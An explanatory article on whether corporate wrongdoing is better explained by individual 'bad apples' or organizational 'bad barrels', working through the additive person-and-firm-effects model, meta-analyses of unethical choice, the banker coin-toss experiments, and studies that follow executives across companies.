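# Bad apples versus bad barrels in explaining corporate wrongdoing

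## What the two explanations claim and how they can be told apart

When a company breaks the law, deceives its customers or goes back on a promise, people usually explain it in one of two ways. A bad-apple explanation attributes the conduct to an individual's lasting traits, such as an executive's dishonesty or recklessness, which would be the same at any company. A bad-barrel explanation attributes it to the organization's culture, incentives and controls. For example, the bonuses rewarded the wrong thing, nobody checked, and most people in the same job would have done much the same. Both names come from the proverb about the rotten apple that spoils the barrel.

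Researchers in business ethics also use a third label, the "bad case", for explanations based on features of the decision itself, such as how large and how near the harm is. Someone who would never falsify a brake test may still skew a sales forecast, because the people it harms are far away and each lose only a little. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), which pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work, covers this explanation alongside those based on the person and the organization.

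Researchers have seldom treated bad apples and bad barrels as mutually exclusive explanations. In 1986 the management scholar Linda Treviño proposed a model in which a person's stage of moral development (roughly, how far someone reasons from principle rather than from fear of punishment or the wish to fit in) affects conduct. As *The Effects of Cognitive Moral Development and Reinforcement Contingencies* restates the model, rewards and punishments at work strengthen or weaken that effect. *Bad Apples in Bad Barrels* (Treviño and Youngblood, 1990) tested both kinds of influence together in an experiment. By 2005, *Experimental Evidence Relating to the Person-Situation Interactionist Model of Ethical Decision Making* (Church, Gaa and colleagues) described this model of interaction between person and situation as widely credited in the field.

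Public debate is cruder, partly because those involved have something at stake. Executives commonly blame "rogue managers" when a fraud comes to light, as Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) note in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*. Critics answer that the problem starts higher up. Business Today's *Why good people do bad things* (2009), drawing on the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, blames the "barrel makers", the leaders who create and maintain the systems in which others do wrong.

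Anyone dealing with a company needs at least a rough idea of whether wrongdoing depends more on the person or the firm. If the person matters, investors and regulators should look up a leader's record elsewhere. If the firm matters, replacing the leader changes little, and effort should go into incentives and controls instead. Outsiders face the same question when judging whether an AI developer will keep its safety commitments once they become costly.

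### The additive model

Labor economists met a problem of the same shape in the study of wages. Some firms pay much more than others on average. Either those firms pay anybody more, or they happen to employ people who would earn well anywhere, and the average wage cannot separate the two. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain the standard way out, which Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced in 1999. It treats a wage (strictly, its logarithm) as the sum of a part that belongs to the worker and a part that belongs to the firm, and it uses workers who change employers to pull the parts apart. Kowaleski and colleagues carried the method over to misconduct at the branches of US financial advisory firms. In words, the model for misconduct is:

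**misconduct of person i at firm j = baseline + person effect of i + firm effect of j + chance**

The baseline is the misconduct rate of an ordinary person at an ordinary firm. The person effect is the part of a misconduct rate that follows an individual from employer to employer. The firm effect is the part that stays with an organization when its people change. Chance covers whatever is specific to one year or one deal. For a leader, it makes sense to count the misconduct in the unit he or she runs, not only the leader's own acts.

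A pure bad-apple explanation amounts to claiming that all firm effects are zero, and a pure bad-barrel explanation to claiming that all person effects are zero. Bad cases, meaning hard decisions, have no term of their own. If they fall on everyone at random, they are part of the chance term, but if one firm's business regularly produces them, they increase that firm's effect. A cause common to all firms is part of the baseline, so it can't be detected by comparing firms. That is a real limitation if Gonin, Palazzo and Hoffrage (2012) are right in *Neither Bad Apple nor Bad Barrel* that the debate overlooks the surrounding society, which they call the "larder".

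### Two firms and one manager

In this invented example, Alder and Birch are firms with sales divisions of equal size. A manager named Reed runs Alder's division, which has 10 rule violations a year. An ordinary manager runs Birch's, which has 4. For now, we assume that every violation is detected and that chance doesn't affect the counts.

Only differences between people and between firms matter here, so the baseline can be 4, with a person effect of zero for any ordinary manager and a firm effect of zero for Birch. Then

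10 = 4 + (Reed's person effect) + (Alder's firm effect),

and the two unknowns must add up to 6. Any split fits. Reed may account for all of the excess or none of it, and more years of the same data from the same two divisions would not help.

Now Reed moves to Birch and takes over its division, while Alder hires another ordinary manager.

| Explanation | Reed's person effect | Alder's firm effect | Reed's record, before and after | Alder without Reed | Birch with Reed |
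|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad apple | 6 | 0 | 10, then 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Bad barrel | 0 | 6 | 10, then 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Some of each | 2 | 4 | 10, then 6 | 8 | 6 |

Reed is what economists call a mover, someone observed at two or more employers, and the move makes two comparisons possible.

*Does misconduct follow the person who moves?* Before Reed moved to Birch, Birch's misconduct rate was the baseline plus Birch's firm effect. After the move, it was the same sum plus Reed's person effect. Subtracting the first rate from the second cancels the baseline and the firm effect, leaving Reed's person effect (strictly, the difference between Reed's effect and that of the manager Reed replaced).

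*Does misconduct stay at the firm when the leader leaves?* If an ordinary manager replaces Reed, any misconduct above the baseline that remains at Alder is Alder's firm effect.

If the additive model holds, the answers must agree, with Birch's violations rising by as much as Alder's fall. In every row of the table, the two firms therefore have 14 violations in total both before and after the move. Bonhomme and colleagues describe the same symmetry in wages, where a worker who moves from the better-paying firm to the worse-paying one loses exactly what a worker moving the other way gains. Researchers can use this symmetry to check the model, but only if they have data from both firms.

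The two explanations can be told apart only when people move between firms. Bonhomme and colleagues point out that if a firm's workers never leave and it never hires, there is no way to know whether the people or the firm account for what happens there. The same is true of a leader who has only ever run one company and still runs it, because even a long record reflects the person and the firm together.

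### Matching

Lax firms choose lax managers, and lax managers look for employers who will not ask many questions, so people and firms do not pair up at random. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) found that US financial advisers with misconduct on their records tended to move to firms that already employed more such advisers. The firms that hired more of those advisers were also less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct. The corresponding pattern in pay is large. Bonhomme and colleagues cite US estimates in which the tendency of high earners to work at high-paying firms accounts for 13% of the variation in annual earnings, compared with 10% for the firms' own pay policies.

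Matching between people and firms can make either comparison misleading. Suppose Reed is ordinary and Alder's incentives cause all 6 of the extra violations. Reed then moves to Cedar, a firm with the same incentives, which recruits from Alder because Alder's people are familiar with its style of work. Reed's record now shows 10 violations at each firm, which looks like the record of a bad apple. Checking Cedar's record before Reed arrived can correct this mistake, because the firm already had 10 violations then.

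The other comparison can fail in the opposite direction. If Reed were the whole cause, but Alder's owners liked the sales figures and hired a second manager of the same kind, violations would stay at 10 and a researcher would wrongly blame the barrel. Owners who keep choosing such managers are arguably a feature of the firm too, but that feature is different from bad controls and needs a different remedy.

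Even when each firm's earlier violation rate is known, a leader's effect can be misjudged, because whatever prompted the change of leader may also affect violations. Birch's board may decide on faster growth, double the sales bonuses and hire Reed to carry out the plan. Violations then rise after Reed arrives, but would have risen under anyone. Or a board may dismiss its leader after a scandal and tighten controls in the same month, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Chance can also mislead, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whoever is in charge, so a firm that dismisses its leader after its worst year will probably improve anyway.

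The additive model allows for lasting matches between lax people and lax firms, but it assumes that moves between firms are unrelated to the chance term. Economists call this assumption exogenous mobility, and Bonhomme and colleagues describe it as controversial. *Modeling Endogenous Mobility in Earnings Determination* (Abowd, McKinney and Schmutte, 2019) introduced two tests of the assumption, and both rejected it in US earnings data. Allowing for non-random moves increased the share of earnings variation explained by individuals and reduced the share explained by employers. The error may not run in the same direction for misconduct.

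The reason for a change of chief executive can matter a lot to what follows. In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found unusually large shifts in company policy after chief executives left for reasons related to the firm's situation, but not after departures with outside causes. They suggest that boards choose a new leader partly for the change they already want. They studied ordinary business policies, not misconduct, but a study of misconduct that treats every change of leader alike has the same problem. One way to address it is to study moves that were not made because of misconduct. Kowaleski and colleagues, for example, separately analyzed supervisors who changed firms after their branch closed, including only branches with no recent misconduct or customer complaints.

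### Interaction

The additive model has a separate problem if person and situation interact, as Treviño argues. It treats Reed's effect as the same at every firm and Alder's as the same under every manager, but with an interaction, Reed's effect would depend on the firm and Alder's on the manager.

In the Alder and Birch example, if Reed breaks rules only where bonuses reward it, and Alder's bonuses tempt only people like Reed, then Alder falls to 4 violations after Reed moves to Birch, and Birch stays at 4. An analyst who follows Reed sees the extra violations stop and blames Alder, while one who watches Alder sees the same thing and blames Reed. Both measure correctly but miss that the extra violations required both Reed and Alder's bonuses. If instead either Reed or Alder's incentives alone were enough to produce 10 violations, both firms would have 10 after the move, because the misconduct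 would follow Reed and also persist at Alder.

The problem is visible in the two firms' combined violations, which number 8 in the first case and 20 in the second instead of the 14 that the additive model requires. A study of only the arrival or only the departure would not reveal it.

The best evidence on how serious this is in practice again comes from wages. Bonhomme and colleagues report that in Swedish data a simple sum of worker and firm effects approximates the spread of wages reasonably well, although interactions exist and past employers affect later pay. For misconduct, an estimated person effect is probably best read as an average over the kinds of firm where that person has worked. It is a fair guide to how the person will behave at another firm of the same kind, but a weaker one for a firm with very different controls.

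Past employers also matter because people may have shaped the firms they left or been shaped by them. Suppose Reed designed Alder's bonus scheme. If Reed leaves, the scheme stays and violations remain at 10, the comparison attributes all 6 extra violations to the firm. That is correct by definition, since the violations stayed with the firm, but Reed created the conditions for them and may well do the same at Birch, too slowly for a first-year comparison to detect. Conversely, a junior manager who picks up bad habits at Alder and takes them to Birch will show a person effect, even though the habits came from Alder. Person and firm effects describe where misconduct goes when people move, but they don't establish who is to blame for it.

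### Detected misconduct

Records include only detected misconduct. People and firms known for past misconduct can also draw closer scrutiny, so such a manager may be caught more often at the next employer without behaving any worse there.

Recorded corporate wrongdoing falls well short of the actual amount. The US government does not measure rates of corporate crime, according to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, so researchers rely on proxies such as complaints and enforcement cases. Soltes (2019), in *The frequency of corporate misconduct*, obtained confidential company records and found that public enforcement statistics significantly understate serious wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much fraud is detected by studying the aftermath of the energy company Enron's collapse in 2001. Suspicion fell on every client of Enron's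 auditor, Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large US listed firms, and new auditors, journalists and short sellers examined those clients' books. The researchers compared how often misconduct that had begun before the scandal surfaced at former Andersen clients and at other firms. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. They treat even that as an upper bound, because the extra scrutiny may not have exposed everything. At a detection rate of one third, a firm with 6 real violations a year has 2 on record. If a manager with a notorious past arrives and inspectors start to catch everything, the record rises to 6, and the manager appears to have caused 4 more violations even though the real number has not changed.

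## What meta-analyses and experiments find

*Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of studies on unethical behavior at work at several thousand. Researchers typically survey employees or students, or give them a written dilemma or a chance to cheat, and look for factors associated with bad conduct. Many of these studies are small and their results conflict, so meta-analyses, which pool the results, are the best place to start.

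### How to read a pooled correlation

In a meta-analysis, researchers collect studies that measured the same two things, such as a personality trait and cheating. They convert the results to a common unit, usually the correlation, and average them, giving larger samples more weight. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

Researchers often then correct the average for measurement error. A short questionnaire captures a trait only roughly, and the noise makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction uses the reliability of each measure, which is 1 if the measure contains no random error:

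**corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)**

For example, if the observed correlation is 0.20 and both measures have a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.27, which estimates how strong the relationship would be with perfect measures. An employer who screens applicants with a real questionnaire would get the weaker prediction, with a correlation of 0.20. The correction also doesn't remove bias, so if people who misbehave tend to hide it, the corrected figure is still wrong.

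Even a correlation of 0.27 is weak. It means the factor accounts for about 7% of the differences in the outcome, a share called the explained variation, which is the square of the correlation. If the trait and the misconduct both follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people who score above average on the trait will also be above average in misconduct, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

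### The main meta-analysis

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño's *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* combines 136 samples totaling 43,914 people, some employees and others university students. The outcome, "unethical choice", includes intentions and behavior. Researchers in this field usually measure intentions by describing a situation and asking people what they would do. To measure behavior, they may ask people what they have done or see whether they cheat on a task.

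The table gives the main correlations as Barends and colleagues report them. A minus sign means that the factor goes with less unethical choice.

| Factor | Explanation it belongs to | Correlation with unethical choice | Explained variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Bad apple | 0.27 | 7% |
| Higher stage of moral development | Bad apple | −0.16 | 3% |
| External locus of control | Bad apple | 0.13 | 2% |
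| Agreement that the act is wrong | Bad case | −0.34 | 12% |
| Principled climate | Bad barrel | −0.31 | 10% |
| Benevolent climate | Bad barrel | −0.29 | 8% |
| Egoistic climate | Bad barrel | 0.14 | 2% |

Machiavellianism is a cynical and manipulative outlook. People with an external locus of control tend to attribute events to luck or other people. An organization's ethical climate is its members' shared sense of what conduct is acceptable. Members put rules first in a principled climate, concern for others in a benevolent one, and self-interest in an egoistic one.

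Age, gender and having a code of conduct made little difference to unethical choices once other factors were taken into account, although enforcing a code was associated with moderately fewer unethical choices. People also made fewer unethical choices when the harm was larger, more likely or sooner, or when it would affect people closer to them.

The figures for apples and barrels are similar in size, but this is weak evidence that the two matter equally, because climate scores come from employees' own perceptions. A cynical employee may describe the firm as cynical and also admit to more misconduct, in which case part of the climate correlation reflects the employee's disposition rather than the firm. This may be why some correlations in the field are so high. In a meta-analysis of 134 samples that Barends and colleagues summarize, employees' ethical behavior had a correlation of 0.61 with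 how ethical they thought their leaders were.

The traits have the opposite problem, because each row covers a single trait measured by questionnaire, whereas a person effect would include everything lasting about an individual. If lasting traits together accounted for 40% of the variation in misconduct, a trait that explained 7% would still miss most of the person effect. A correlation also depends on how much the factor varies among the people in the sample. Climate may hardly vary within a single company, so it can't explain much of the difference in conduct between employees there, even if it strongly affects how all of them behave.

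The classification of factors is also debatable. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* treats the strongest factor in the table, agreement that the act is wrong, as a feature of the decision. Barends and colleagues discuss agreement among peers as a feature of the organization, which seems just as reasonable, since a firm can do a lot to shape what its staff regard as wrong.

### When several causes compete

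If manipulative people gather at firms with an egoistic climate, the correlation for the trait partly reflects the effect of the climate, and the correlation for the climate partly reflects the effect of the trait. Kish-Gephart and colleagues therefore also fitted a structural equation model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

An invented number shows how much this can matter. Suppose Machiavellianism and an egoistic climate have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. If these were the only two factors, their separate contributions, on the same scale as a correlation, would be:

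- Machiavellianism: (0.27 − 0.3 × 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) = 0.25
- Egoistic climate: (0.14 − 0.3 × 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) = 0.06

The trait keeps nearly all of its weight and the climate loses more than half. With other numbers the trait could be the loser.

In their model, the researchers found many contributing causes and no dominant one. Ethical culture, a broader measure of how an organization encourages or discourages good conduct, explained nothing beyond what climate and code enforcement did. No demographic variable independently predicted intentions. The researchers called for more studies that examine different kinds of causes together. Without such studies, researchers have to build models using the link between traits and conduct from one set of people and the link between climate and conduct from another.

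Kish-Gephart and colleagues also checked whether the results differed between intentions and behavior, and were surprised that several factors predicted behavior better than intentions. If people first weighed right and wrong and then acted on their decision, a factor should predict the decision better than the act. The researchers suggest that some misconduct results more from an "ethical impulse" than from an "ethical calculus". If so, surveys that ask what people would do may understate how much some of these factors matter.

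### Experiments that change the situation

Surveys can't establish the direction of cause, because employees who have bent the rules may make themselves feel better by saying that everybody does it. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different conditions. Belle and Cantarelli (2017), in *What Causes Unethical Behavior?*, pooled 137 such experiments from 73 articles.

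Each effect is the difference between the averages of two groups, in standard deviations. Monitoring had one of the largest effects, reducing unethical behavior by 0.84 standard deviations across 19 experiments with 2,575 people. Social influences, such as seeing others misbehave, increased it by 0.48 across 33 experiments with 3,681 people. Reminders of moral standards, such as a code of ethics, reduced it by 0.43. If the groups are equal in size, effects of 0.84 and 0.48 correspond to correlations of about 0.39 and 0.23. The effect of monitoring is larger than any figure in the table above, although the outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison.

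This is good evidence that barrels matter, but we can learn little from it about how much apples matter. An experimenter can monitor half of the participants but can't give half of them a different character. Experiments therefore mostly test situational causes, however important character may be.

Barends and colleagues list greed, egocentrism and self-justification as individual factors, relying on Belle and Cantarelli's results. But the experimenters had mostly varied features of the barrel or the case, such as whether money was at stake, whether people were competing and whether a convenient excuse was available. The classification matters because self-justification is one of only two individual factors whose effect Barends and colleagues rate as large. The other is authoritarianism, an unconditional acceptance of authority, which surprisingly went with more resistance to a supervisor's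 unethical requests.

A synthesis of 14 earlier reviews and 21 single studies concludes that no one factor explains unethical behavior and that there are no "silver bullets". That seems right, but the synthesis set out to include only studies with medium or large effects, so its long list of causes can't show how many other suspected causes turned out to matter little.

Some of the organizational findings are more specific than a general appeal to culture. Very difficult goals combined with financial rewards may lead to more misconduct, especially among people who fall just short of the target. Sanctions deter less when leaders justify them as a deterrent, perhaps because staff feel distrusted.

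### Leaders as part of the barrel

An unethical manager may be a bad apple, but is also part of the barrel for the staff. Harun and Taib (2026), in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, pooled research on how closely unethical leadership is associated with employee misconduct meant to help the employer, such as hiding information from customers. Most corporate scandals are closer to this kind of misconduct than to stealing from the company.

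A meta-analysis combined 20 results from 12 studies with 6,892 participants, mainly in China and the United States. Unethical leadership correlated at about 0.28 with employee misconduct, which means it explained about 8% of the variation in misconduct. The analysis used a broad definition of unethical leadership that covered abusive and authoritarian bosses as well as those who broke rules for the firm's benefit.

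The results behind the average vary widely, and Harun and Taib estimate that 92% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. They excluded one outlying result, and including it lowers the average to about 0.23. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. One statistical test indicated such a bias, but another showed no sign of missing studies.

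Including unpublished studies can substantially change a meta-analysis's estimate in this field. In a meta-analysis summarized by Barends and colleagues, Bedi and Schat (2013) found that the correlation between office politics and misconduct at work was 0.50 in published studies and 0.32 in unpublished ones.

A link between managers' conduct and their staff's also doesn't prove that the managers influenced the staff. Both may have learned their conduct from the firm, or the firm may have hired both because they were willing to bend rules. Three of the samples avoid this problem because they come from experiments, but the participants were responding to an imaginary boss in a written scenario.

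### An experiment with an in-basket

For *Bad Apples in Bad Barrels*, Treviño and Youngblood used an in-basket exercise, in which participants play a manager dealing with letters and memos, and some of the decisions involve ethics. One group was told that the company had rewarded someone else, another that it had punished someone, and a control group was told neither. The researchers also measured each participant's stage of moral development and locus of control.

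They then used path analysis to separate direct influences on decisions from those that worked through participants' expectations of what would happen to them if they acted ethically or unethically. Moral development had a direct effect. Locus of control affected decisions both directly and through expectations. News of a reward affected decisions only through expectations, and news of a punishment had no direct effect.

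This seems to favor the bad-apples explanation, partly because indirect effects tend to be small. An indirect effect is the product of its steps, so two steps of 0.3 each give only 0.09. The exercise also gave the company little chance to influence participants, who brought a lifetime of moral development but knew the company only from a few pieces of paper. Real employees spend years seeing who gets promoted and who gets fired, and their own pay is at stake. A company could therefore have a strong effect at work even though its effect in the exercise was weak.

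*Bad Apples in Bad Barrels Revisited* (Ashkanasy, Windsor and Treviño, 2006) used another in-basket exercise, this time with managers. Information about the company's reward system changed what the managers expected to happen to them. How those expectations affected their decisions depended on their personal characteristics. This supports Treviño's view that person and situation interact.

### Bankers and coin tosses

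Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) ran the best-known experiment on corporate culture and dishonesty, reported in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing in advance which side could earn them $20 per toss. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average close to 50% wins.

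Before the tosses, a randomly chosen group of the bankers answered questions about their job, and the rest answered questions about unrelated matters. Those asked about unrelated matters reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with honesty. Those asked about their job reported 58.2%, and the researchers estimate that about 26% of them cheated. If the job questions had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred.

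In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal said the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or dishonest people choose banking. Random assignment helps answer it. Both groups were bankers, so the gap between them can't come from who chooses to work in a bank. The first group also reported almost honestly, which counts against the idea that this bank attracted unusually dishonest people.

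It is less clear that the gap measures the bank's culture. Questions about work may remind employees of the public image of bankers as well as the habits of their colleagues. Maréchal and colleagues had earlier found that prison inmates cheated more in a coin-tossing game when reminded of their criminal past, even though no employer's culture was involved. Staff in core units such as private banking were more dishonest than support staff, but the questions about work did not affect core staff more strongly.

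Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the test on employees of two banks, 148 in the Middle East and 620 in Asia, according to Inverse. Unlike in the original study, thinking about work did not make either group significantly more dishonest. Too few participants is unlikely to be the reason, at least in Asia, where the sample was almost five times as large as the original one.

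The first result may have been a fluke, or banks may really differ, which is the explanation Rahwan and colleagues emphasize. The original bank did trading and investment, while the later ones were commercial banks in other parts of the world. If only some banks have a culture that encourages cheating, that would fit the bad-barrel explanation well. It would also mean that results from one firm can't support conclusions about a whole industry.

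The banks studied later may also make the industry look better than it is. The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only 2 commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Cohn and colleagues responded that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to participate. This is plausible, and the problem extends beyond banking. A firm with a bad culture has good reason to keep researchers out, so studies that need the employer's permission may miss the worst firms.

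### From students and staff to executives

Very little of this research examined senior executives. In Belle and Cantarelli's collection, 77% of the experiments used students and 63% took place in a laboratory. The surveys mostly cover ordinary employees, who often describe their own behavior.

The kinds of misconduct also differ. Lying about a coin toss for $20 takes a moment and has no obvious victim, while hiding a safety defect can take months and involve many people who have time to think about it. Barends and colleagues excluded studies of criminal behavior and corruption from their review, which rules out much of what people mean by a corporate scandal. Many of the included studies measure "counterproductive" behavior, a category that ranges from theft and sabotage to withdrawal from work. Much of this harms the employer, whereas executives who mislead regulators may be trying to protect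 the company.

Character could matter more or less among executives than these studies suggest. Executives have more freedom than clerks and fewer people checking on them, so their character can affect their behavior more. But they have all come through a long selection process. If that process favors a certain type of person, executives may differ less from each other than students do, and a trait that hardly varies among them can't explain why some break the rules and others don't.

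The pooled evidence on personality is only suggestive. In a meta-analysis of 245 samples, O'Boyle and colleagues (2012) found that counterproductive behavior correlated at 0.43 with narcissism, 0.25 with Machiavellianism and 0.07 with psychopathy. According to Barends and colleagues, the links for narcissism and Machiavellianism were stronger among people in positions of authority.

Executives also help create the conditions they work under, whereas participants in an experiment can only respond to conditions the researcher sets. If a chief executive weakens the compliance department, a survey at that company may record a bad climate, even though one person caused it.

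Finally, none of these studies observed the same person at two employers, so they can't separate person effects from firm effects.

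## Executives followed from one company to another

Company accounts and enforcement records cover the senior executives whom surveys and laboratory experiments mostly miss. Researchers can match these records to lists of who ran each company in each year, then compare what happened under the same person at two companies. Economists first used this method to study ordinary business decisions, such as how much a company borrows, and later to study lawbreaking and false accounts.

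### How to estimate a manager's effect

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, asked whether top managers bring a recognizable way of running a company to their next job. They matched lists of senior executives at large US companies between 1969 and 1999 with the companies' accounts. They kept only firms with at least one executive who also appeared at another firm, for at least three years at each. This left about 600 firms and just over 500 executives who had moved, 117 of them from one chief executive post to another.

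For each business policy, they fitted a version of the additive model:

**policy of a firm in a given year = year effect + firm effect + measured features of the firm + manager effects + chance**

A single regression estimates all the parts at once, but it is easier to follow as a sequence. With borrowing as the example:

1. Subtract the firm's own average and the average for that year. A firm that always borrows heavily then tells us nothing about its current manager.
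2. Subtract whatever the firm's size and profitability would predict. What remains is called the residual.
3. Give each mover a fixed effect, a constant that applies in all of that person's years at both firms, and choose the constants that fit the residuals best.
4. Compare the explained variation, or R², with and without these constants.

A manager needs similar residuals at both firms to get a large constant. If borrowing is 4 points above the norm during the manager's years at the first firm and 2 points above it at the second, the constant will be roughly 3. If it is 4 points above at one and 4 points below at the other, the constant will be close to zero.

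Executives who ran one firm for the whole period can't have a separate constant, because it would cover exactly the same years as the firm's. Those who ran one firm for only part of the period could have one, but it would also reflect anything else unusual about those years. Bertrand and Schoar left this second group out to be cautious. When they included it, the manager effects became stronger, as they had expected.

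Extra constants always increase R², even if they are meaningless, so researchers also report an adjusted R² that makes a deduction for each one. The manager constants increased adjusted R² by more than 4 percentage points on average, with a gain of about 11 points for the number of acquisitions and only 2 for borrowing. The differences between managers were large. Those at the upper quartile added 0.44 acquisitions a year and those at the lower quartile subtracted 0.49, when the average firm made about 0.7. Bertrand and Schoar also used F-tests to check whether each set of constants improved the fit by more than chance would explain, and most sets passed.

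The researchers then tested whether managers carried their habits from one firm to the next. When a manager's first firm had borrowed 1 point more than expected, the second borrowed about half a point more than expected. The relationship nearly disappeared in a placebo test that treated each manager as having joined the second firm three years before the real date, so the changes there generally came after the manager arrived.

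This doesn't prove that the managers caused the policy changes, since a board may already want a change, hire someone to make it, and wait for that person to arrive before starting. Bertrand and Schoar accept this and claim only that policies change systematically with who is at the top.

### Adding executives who never move

Few executives run two large companies, so a study limited to movers is small and may be unrepresentative. The connectedness method, which comes from the same 1999 work on wages as the additive model, lets researchers use the movers to study their colleagues as well.

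In the example of Alder and Birch, suppose Reed's move shows that Alder's firm effect is 4 violations a year and Birch's is zero. Another manager has spent an entire career at Alder and has 9 violations a year. Subtracting the baseline of 4 and Alder's firm effect of 4 leaves a person effect of 1, even though this manager never changed firms. But this estimate depends on Reed's record, so if an unlucky year made Alder's firm effect look 2 too high, the estimates for all of Alder's other managers would be 2 too low.

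Executives who change companies link those companies into groups, and the method can compare people only within a group. If no executive has moved between two sets of companies, even indirectly, researchers cannot tell whether one set has worse managers or worse controls.

The spell method gives a separate constant to every pairing of a manager and a firm, so Reed at Alder and Reed at Birch count as two unrelated cases. It can include every manager, even those who never changed firms. But it shows only that outcomes at a firm shift when the leader changes. The shift may come from the person, the person's fit with the firm, or something else that happened in those years.

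### Chief executives and federal violations

In the doctoral thesis *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, Kutter (2022) applied the connectedness method to lawbreaking. The data come from Violation Tracker, a database that the organization Good Jobs First compiles from enforcement actions. They include 28,590 violations of US federal rules from 2000 to 2018, with penalties totaling $57.3 billion, at 772 listed companies outside finance and utilities.

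Workplace safety accounts for 69% of the violations but 5% of the penalties. Financial offenses make up 2% of the violations and 39% of the penalties. A count of violations is therefore mostly a count of safety citations, which will depend partly on how many dangerous sites a company has and how often inspectors visit them.

Kutter could use only 272 of these firms to estimate CEO effects. They had 626 chief executives, 149 of whom moved between firms, and provided 3,137 annual observations. Kutter used the logarithm of one plus the number of violations so that a few companies with very large counts would not dominate the results.

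The model's R² is 0.81, which means that it accounts for 81% of the variation in this measure. Kutter then divided the 81% among the model's parts. Each part's contribution is its covariance with the outcome, a measure of how closely the two rise and fall together, relative to the outcome's total variance:

**contribution of CEO effects = covariance of CEO effects with violations ÷ variance of violations**

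The contributions add up to the model's R² of 0.8093. The headline figure of 55.79% is the CEO effects' share of that R², so it leaves out the 19% of variation that the model doesn't explain. CEO effects account for about 45% of all variation (0.5579 × 0.8093).

| Part of the model | Share of explained variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| CEO effects | 55.8% | 45.2% |
| Firm effects | 39.7% | 32.1% |
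| Measured features of the firm, and year | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Unexplained | – | 19.1% |

Kutter calls 55.79% a minimum because the CEO share was higher for whether a company had any violation in a year (57%) and for the size of its penalties (65%). But those models explain less overall, so CEO effects account for about 37% of all variation in whether there was a violation and about 41% in penalties, compared with 45% for the number of violations.

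Even 45% would be a large share for one person in a company with thousands of employees, and it may be too high for several reasons. The sample has only about five annual observations per chief executive. Even if violations were random numbers, fitting 626 constants, one for each chief executive, to 3,137 observations would explain about 20% of the variation on average. The adjusted R² of 0.74 corrects for this, but the correction assumes that each year is independent of the last.

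The sample also has too few moves to connect the firms well. Each move can join at most two groups of firms into one, so if each of the 149 movers worked at two firms, the 272 firms still form at least 123 separate groups. A typical group would have two or three firms, often linked by a single person. The method's inferences about the other executives in that group then depend on that one person's career. The data can't show whether differences between groups come from people or firms, so the split depends on a convention in the calculation.

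Of the 626 chief executives in the sample, 477 never changed firms. Kutter explains that including them shifts the balance toward manager effects, because colleagues at the same firm share a firm effect, which therefore can't explain any difference between them. In simulations reported in *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023), the standard fixed-effects estimator erred in the same direction, exaggerating how much people differ.

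### Do the same executives break different rules?

If some chief executives are generally dishonest or reckless, those with more violations of one type should also have more of the others. Kutter estimated separate CEO effects for four types of offense and correlated them. The table shows the correlations between effects estimated from whether a company had any violation of each type in a year. A rank correlation uses only the order of the executives' estimated effects, so extreme estimates matter less.

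| Types of offense | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety and environmental | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Fair employment and environmental | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Workplace safety and fair employment | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Financial and workplace safety | −0.28 | 0.25 |
| Financial and fair employment | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Financial and environmental | −0.08 | −0.07 |

The three non-financial types are weakly correlated with one another on either measure. A rank correlation of 0.24 means that an executive's position on one list accounts for about 6% of the variation in position on the other. Noise in the estimates will have weakened the correlations, but a shared cause may have created some of them. A company that opens factories has more opportunities to break both safety and pollution rules, so an executive who likes to build factories would have a person effect without being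 dishonest.

Kutter concludes from the rank correlations that chief executives affect financial and non-financial misconduct differently. This conclusion is less secure, because the two correlation measures have opposite signs for financial and workplace safety offenses, and the rank correlation shrinks from −0.28 to −0.07 when the outcome is instead the number of violations. The data don't show that a single trait is behind all kinds of lawbreaking, but they also give no good reason to think that safety offenders are unusually honest with money.

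CEO effects were also much weaker for financial offenses. The model's adjusted R² was 0.09 for financial offenses and 0.51 for environmental ones. Kutter found no meaningful CEO effect when looking only at accounting fraud and other securities violations.

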